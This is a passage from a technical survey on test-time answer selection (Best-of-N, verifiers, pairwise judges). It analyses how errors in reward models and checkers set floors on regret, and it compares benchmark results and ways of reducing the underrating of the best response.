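Their lower bound is ε · C_uni / (2√2), for K equally likely answers and ε up to √2/(3K). In the proof, the preference model favours y_1 over every other answer by a small margin δ and rates the others as equal. In the first of two possible worlds, y_1 beats y_2 by 3δ. In the second, y_2 beats y_1 by δ. The preference model is off by 2δ on that one pair in both worlds, so its answers can't be used to tell which world is the real one. A selector that picks y_1 with probability p has a gap of at least 2(1 − p)δ in the first world and 2pδ in the second, so the gap is at least δ in at least one of them. With ten equally likely answers and ε = 0.01, the lower bound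 is 0.035 and the upper bound, which takes 212 candidates, is 0.30.

The floor is proportional to C_uni, whereas in the reward-based bounds it is proportional to the square root. A pair of answers that each have probability 1/C comes up only once or twice in C² random pairs, so the error on that pair can be of order C · ε, while the error on a single answer is at most √C · ε. A more serious limitation is that C_uni depends on the rarest answer. A language model can produce almost any text with some tiny probability, so for essays C_uni is enormous and the guarantee is vacuous.

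With 64 candidates from a Llama 3 model, Best-of-Nash raised the win rate against reference answers from 62.9% to 73.5% on summaries and from 44.1% to 68.8% on general requests. Choosing the candidate with the highest average preference did almost as well, at 72.5% and 67.9%. Hosseini and colleagues explain that in 73.8% of batches one candidate beat every other, and the equilibrium is then that candidate. Cycles therefore mattered in at most about a quarter of batches.

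### Verifiers that accept or reject

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) uses two numbers to describe the error of a verifier, a scorer that gives only a yes or no. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the language model is right with probability s, the verifier accepts a share s_ver = s · TPR + (1 − s) · FPR of all answers.

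The simplest selector draws answers until the verifier accepts one, which takes 1/s_ver draws on average. Mukherjee and colleagues write its regret in terms of the difference TPR − FPR, known as Youden's index. Compared with a target that is always right, their expression simplifies to

(1 − s) · FPR / s_ver

which is just the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The formula found by Agrawal and colleagues is the special case with a TPR of 100%. With s and FPR both at 10%, lowering the TPR from 100% to 50% raises the share from 47% to 64%, so false negatives do harm whenever there are also false positives.

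With a fixed batch, the chance that the verifier accepts nothing is (1 − s_ver)^N, which quickly approaches zero as N grows. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is a floor that does not change with N. Mukherjee and colleagues do not consider k, but accepted draws are independent, so the chance that all k accepted answers are wrong shrinks with k in the same way as the Laplace plateau. If 47% of accepted answers are wrong, three accepted answers are all wrong about 10% of the time.

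If a wrong answer is worse than no answer, a plateau is the best case. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models programs that must pass imperfect unit tests. As attempts continue, the chance of a correct program falls and the chance of a false positive rises, so the best number of attempts was three or fewer even when computation was free. When the penalty for a false positive was ten times the value of a correct program, the best number was zero for almost every language model. The plateau formula applies to a single question. Across many questions, the easy ones tend to drop out early, so the later attempts go to the hard ones.

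The false-positive rate also depends on which language model writes the programs. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* confirms on three coding benchmarks that the rate correlates with the model's accuracy on a single attempt. A rate measured with one model may therefore be wrong for another.

### The measures compared

The table omits constant factors from the terms. The win-rate entries are for the top-N/M method, and the entries for k that go beyond the published theorems come from the arguments above.

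| Error and goal | Falls as N grows | Stays as N grows | Effect of k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, expected reward | C* · exp(−N/(32C*)) | ε_opt + √(C* · ε_RM² / k) | Shrinks the average part as 1/√k |
| Pairwise error, win-rate | 1/N | M · ε_pw + E_M | Not in the theorem; with a filter, shrinks the average part as 1/k |
| Exponentially weighted error, expected reward | √(log(1 + C_r̂/N)) | √ε_β · (√C_r̂ + √C*) + (log C*)/β | Not in the theorem; none if only the largest error is limited |
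| Preference error, duality gap | No separate term | ε · C_uni | Not in the theorem |
| True- and false-positive rates, accuracy | (1 − s_ver)^N | (1 − s) · FPR / s_ver | Not in the theorem; shrinks the floor exponentially for independent draws |

Every row includes a floor set by the scorer's error. Lower bounds show that no selector can avoid this floor for squared error, pairwise error or preference error, and the tied answers above show the same for the largest error. The verifier formula is exact for the selector that takes the first accepted answer.

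The square root of the coverage coefficient and the 1/√k rate are specific to squared error. So is the result that even a well-tuned Best-of-N can fall short of optimal. Submitting more answers can help under other error measures too, but the benefit requires either a limit on total error that must be divided among many overrated answers, or errors that are independent between draws.

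## Measuring and lowering the error at the best response

Comparing a selector with a perfect one on the same pool separates the loss due to sampling from the loss due to scoring, which is the only part that ε_opt can affect:

Regret = [ r*(y*) − E(best in pool) ] + [ E(best in pool) − E(best submitted) ]

Here "best" means the highest true reward. The first bracket is the loss of a perfect selector. It falls as N grows and doesn't depend on k, because a perfect selector needs only one submission. The second bracket is the loss from scoring.

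Submitting a longer list of answers may remove a scoring loss, so the loss alone does not establish a floor. To look for one, researchers should record for each question whether the language model produced the correct answer, whether that answer passed the filter, and where the reward model ranked it. Best-of-N missed eight AIME problems with ten submissions. For each of these, the remedy is a larger k if the correct answer ranked eleventh, and a larger N if the language model never produced it.

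### The gap to a perfect selector

*Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (Hu, 2026) compared several selectors, each choosing one answer from the same fixed pool of five candidates per question. One benchmark was GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Three runs with Qwen3.6-35B gave 594 pools. The first candidate was right in 283 of them, and at least one of the five was right in 301. A perfect selector could therefore add only 18 correct answers, or 3.03 percentage points, over always choosing the first candidate.

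In 520 of the pools, all five candidates gave the same letter, so there was nothing to select. When a language model from the same family chose among the candidates, it corrected 5 of the 18 recoverable cases but replaced 15 right answers with wrong ones, for a net loss of 1.7 points. In 293 pools, no candidate was right, so neither a better reward model nor a longer list drawn from the pool could have helped. The three-point gap can vary on the same benchmark. It was 0.67 points with a weaker language model, and Hu notes that more varied sampling could also change it.

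Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, ran a similar comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks that hidden tests grade. GPT-5.4 nano wrote eight patches per task. Language-model critics then filtered the patches, and pairwise comparisons picked one. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. (Both papers write k for the number of candidates, which is N here.)

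| Task and selector | One answer, no selection | Selector | Perfect selector | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, language model (Hu) | 47.6 | 46.0 | 50.7 | Negative |
| LiveCodeBench, language model (Hu) | 72.3 | 75.8 | 84.1 | 30% |
| LiveCodeBench, visible tests (Hu) | 72.3 | 80.5 | 84.1 | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified, critics and comparisons (Sunkaraneni and colleagues) | 67.0 | 76.4 | 79.0 | 78% |
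| MATH, levels 4 and 5 (Sunkaraneni and colleagues) | 48.8 | 71.2 | 75.0 | 85% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the system failed on 118 tasks. For 105 of them, no patch in the pool was correct, and only 13 were scoring failures, a loss of 2.6 points. Any floor for this selector and these pools is therefore at most 2.6 points, because a floor is the part of the scoring loss that would remain at a larger k. Doubling the pool to 16 patches raised the perfect selector's result only from 79.0% to 79.2%.

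### What it would take to see the floor

To isolate the regret caused by underrating the best response, one can keep the reward model's score for that response, replace every other score with the true reward, and let the selector choose again. No other response is then overrated, so any remaining regret comes from ε_opt alone. In the earlier translation example with ten near-misses, only the best translation has a wrong score, so the test changes nothing and the whole regret of 0.04 comes from ε_opt.

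Di and colleagues used GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME24, which grade answers as right or wrong. Because these benchmarks have no near-misses, they can't reveal a floor of this kind, except in the unusual case where the correct answer scores exactly 0. The experiments fairly test the frequency filter, but not the theorem's ε_opt term.

Marking errors could even look like a regret floor. Di and colleagues grouped answers with a rule-based program for mathematical equivalence. If such a program fails to match two equal expressions, it splits the correct answer into two groups, and each is more likely to fall below the filter's threshold. *Checking the Checkers* cites a different rule-based checker that produced 10.4% false negatives on MATH-500, about the share of problems that Best-of-Majority left unsolved with ten submissions. This problem matters much less on the AIME, where every answer is a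 whole number.

Graded tasks are more suitable because they allow near-misses. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, with four replies to each prompt and a reference score from 0 to 1 for every reply. The judge, GPT-5, picked the best reply 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick. Its picks achieved 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect selector would have made.

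A standard accuracy check would have missed most of this problem. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all replies, but only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement was about which prompts tend to get good replies, which doesn't help in choosing between replies to one prompt. *RMGAP* (2026) also tested selection from four replies, and its strongest reward model found the best one only about 49% of the time.

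These failures to rank the best reply first could come from underrating it or from overrating another. No published experiment appears to measure ε_opt directly. Where the correct answer is known, ε_opt can be calculated by subtracting that answer's score from 1, but the result, like the average error, depends on how an arbitrary score scale is converted to run from 0 to 1. On open-ended tasks, nobody knows the best possible response, so the best reply in the pool would have to stand in for it.

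The nearest thing to a direct measurement of error at the best response is for checkers that only accept or reject. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrites a reference answer in a mathematically equivalent form (such as 0.5 for 1/2) and has the checker compare the two. Every rejection is therefore a false negative, and no human has to judge it. The paper argues that checkers' errors in practice are systematic, not random.

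### Exact checkers

The lower bound on regret holds for a fixed scorer, so lowering the floor requires new information about the true reward. An exact checker provides all of that information, which makes both ε_opt and ε_RM zero. One submission is then enough, and any remaining regret comes from sampling.

Exact checkers are rare. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) lists three checks that can certify an answer: running code against tests, checking a proof with a proof assistant, and comparing a number with an answer key. It adds that a wrong program can pass a finite set of tests. A proof assistant confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone must check that this statement matches the original question. Translating research proofs into formal language also takes a lot of work (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert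 Review*). An answer key exists only for questions whose answers are already known, though it can help measure and train a scorer for other questions.

Even with an answer key, the program that compares answers against it can be wrong. *TinyV* (2025) examined 226,000 answers that a widely used rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. The most common causes were differences in language, formatting and notation. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three such checkers on a dataset whose answer formats vary more than those in mathematics. At least 98% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they accepted only 35% to 58% of all correct answers.

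If the checker rejects the best response, ε_opt is 1. A right-or-wrong task can have a floor only in this case. Sampling more candidates helps only if the language model also writes the answer in a form that the checker accepts. Better matching of equivalent answers can remedy this with little effort. On 750 pools of hard MATH problems, Hu compared ordinary majority voting with a selector that recognized symbolically equivalent answers. The selector corrected 39 of voting's errors and introduced 4, for a gain of 4.7 points.

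For code, the gain from selection depends heavily on the quality of the tests. On LiveCodeBench, the visible tests agreed with the official tests on 93.0% of candidates, and selecting with them gained 8.1 points. Tests generated by a language model agreed on 53.1% of candidates, and selecting with them gained 2.7 points. At least one candidate passed the generated tests on only 36% of the tasks, and on the rest the selector fell back on the first candidate. Hu calls the visible tests a partial oracle, because a real user may not have tests that good.

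### A second scorer

Where no exact check exists, a second scorer may recognize a good answer that the first one underrates. Suppose the selector takes the higher of the two scores for each answer. The best response is then underrated only by the smaller of the two scorers' errors:

ε_opt = min( ε_opt,1 , ε_opt,2 )

Overrating can get worse, but the squared error on any answer is at most the sum of the two scorers' squared errors. If the scorers have the same average error, ε_RM² therefore at most doubles, and submitting twice as many answers offsets that. With C* = 1,000, an average error of 0.02 for each scorer and k = 100, the term √(C* · ε_RM² / k) rises from 0.06 to at most 0.09. If the scorers underrate the best response by 0.2 and 0.05, the floor term is 0.05. The second scorer alone would have a slightly better bound, but the selector has no way to identify the better scorer on a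 given question.

The gain depends on the scorers failing on different answers, but they often fail on the same ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* used eight language models as judges and compared a single verdict from a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such verdicts. On GPQA, the majority vote raised accuracy by 1.2 points with 4 candidates and 4.8 points with 64. On MATH-500, the change was between −0.3 and +0.1 points. For a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers, at least six of the eight judges gave the wrong verdict, so a majority vote mostly repeated the mistake.

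Extra verdicts also use computation that could produce more candidates. That paper counted one verdict as the same amount of computation as one candidate. On GPQA, always using nine verdicts fell 3.8 points short of the best allocation, while always using one fell 2.6 points short. Combining many verifiers into a single score also had mixed results. Choosing the candidate with the highest combined score solved 86% to 93% of MATH-500, compared with about 81% for the judges, but only about 43% of GPQA, below the result from a single judge's verdict.

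A scorer from another model family is not necessarily better. On LiveCodeBench, Hu's selector from a different family gained 2.0 points and the one from the same family gained 3.5, but the different-family selector was also a smaller model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of family.

Giving the same judge more information can work better than adding another judge. Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested this on a fixed pool of patches from Qwen3.6-27B. Letting the judge read the whole code repository raised the share of tasks solved from 67.0% to 69.6% and the recovered share of the gap from 24% to 40%. Because the pool was fixed, the gain came entirely from better information about quality, but each judgement took much longer.

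Changing the question can also help, because a judge that gives two replies the same score may still pick the better one when asked to compare them. Landesberg's judge gave equal scores to 67% of pairs of similar replies. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking it directly which reply was better raised the share of the possible gain it captured from 21.1% to 61.2%. That set included 500 easy control pairs, which inflated both figures, and the benefit was less consistent with four replies under a limited budget.

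### Asking the same verifier again

A typical reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so repeating the call leaves ε_opt unchanged. A language-model judge's scores can vary between calls, and averaging them reduces the random part of its error. Suppose a judge underrates the best response by 0.10 on average, with a random error of standard deviation 0.20. Its root-mean-square error is 0.22 with one call, falls to 0.11 after averaging sixteen calls, and approaches 0.10 as the number of calls grows.

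Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that if a judge prefers the better of two candidates with probability at least ½ + σ, and its r votes are independent, the majority is wrong with probability at most exp(−2rσ²). Repository access raised the measured σ from 0.04 to 0.09. At 0.09, the bound guarantees an error below 5% after about 185 votes. The guarantee requires σ to be positive for every pair, but the measured value is an average. If the judge usually prefers the worse candidate in some pair, more votes make the majority more likely to be wrong about that pair.

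On the patches from GPT-5.4 nano, selecting with one vote per pair solved 75.5% of tasks at $0.97 per task, and selecting with three votes solved 76.2% at $1.10. Votes beyond the third added little.

Nie and colleagues found the same levelling-off for mathematical proofs, with up to 64 judgements of each proof. They aim to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while rejecting at most a fixed share of valid ones, an objective closely related to ε_opt. Their alternative to repeated voting, OSVerify, searches the proof and its parts for possible errors, then checks whether each one is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof.

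With gpt-oss-120b as the verifier and at most 5% of valid proofs rejected, OSVerify caught 70.4% of invalid proofs on Putnam100, a set of university competition problems, while voting caught 38.4%. On research-level problems, OSVerify caught 58.0% and voting caught 35.9%. OSVerify also did better when both methods had the same token budget. These figures are somewhat inflated because Nie and colleagues set the rejection thresholds on the same proofs they used for evaluation.

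### Training on answers the scorer underrates

Adding excellent answers to the training set lowers the upper bound on ε_opt implied by the average error. If the root-mean-square error on the training answers to a question is 0.02, raising the best response's share of those answers from one in 1,000 to one in ten lowers the bound from 0.63 to 0.06. This applies only to questions whose best response is in the training set. On new questions, the benefit depends on what the scorer has learned from the training questions.

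Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, studied the related problem of training a language model against a reward model. In their analysis, errors on the best answers do by far the most damage. A stronger language model can easily supply excellent answers, but a reward model trained directly on them may learn superficial features of the stronger model's style. Zhang and colleagues instead used these answers to write rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for each prompt. GPT-4.1 compared the two highest-scoring answers and added criteria that distinguished them. In the fullest version, it repeated this with further pairs.

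They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each version of the rubrics and compared it with the stronger Qwen3-8B. On general prompts, its win rate was 31.3% with the initial rubrics, 33.5% after refinement with one pair of good answers, 36.8% with one pair of excellent answers, and 39.7% with four varied pairs of excellent answers. The method needs answers from strong models for every prompt, plus a model to check each criterion. GPT-4.1 also judged the final comparisons, so the gains may partly reflect its preferences. The experiment measures the trained model's quality, not ε_opt.

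Nie and colleagues trained their error-checking step more directly against false rejections. For every valid proof in the training set, they labelled all the proposed errors as not serious enough to reject the proof. On Putnam100, the share of invalid proofs caught without rejecting any valid ones rose from 0% to 85.8%. On the research-level problems, which were less like the training data, it rose from 50.4% to 57.8%. At a 5% limit on false rejections, the trained version reached 58% on the research-level problems with a little over a quarter of the computation.

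### How caution can make underrating worse

Methods that penalize or discard uncertain answers protect against overrating, but they can increase ε_opt. If a selector subtracts a penalty from each score, the best response is underrated by its original error plus its penalty. Suppose the best essay scores 0.95 and a rival scores 0.90. If the best essay is penalized 0.10 for being unusual and the rival is penalized 0.02, the rival wins by 0.88 to 0.85. Taking the lower of two scorers' scores has the same drawback. An answer is then overrated only if both scorers overrate it, but ε_opt becomes the larger of their two errors on the best response.

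Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured this trade-off on hard MATH problems. A cheap verifier, gpt-4o-mini, accepted 42% of the wrong answers, while a stronger one, gpt-4.1, accepted about 5%. However, gpt-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers, though only 39% were wrong. Those figures imply that it rejected roughly 15% of the correct answers.

False rejections do the most harm when there is no other candidate. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a software agent solved 32.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with one attempt. Submitting the patch only if a verifier rated it at least 50% likely to be correct cut this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected nearly a quarter of the correct patches. The paper's planning method selected no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.
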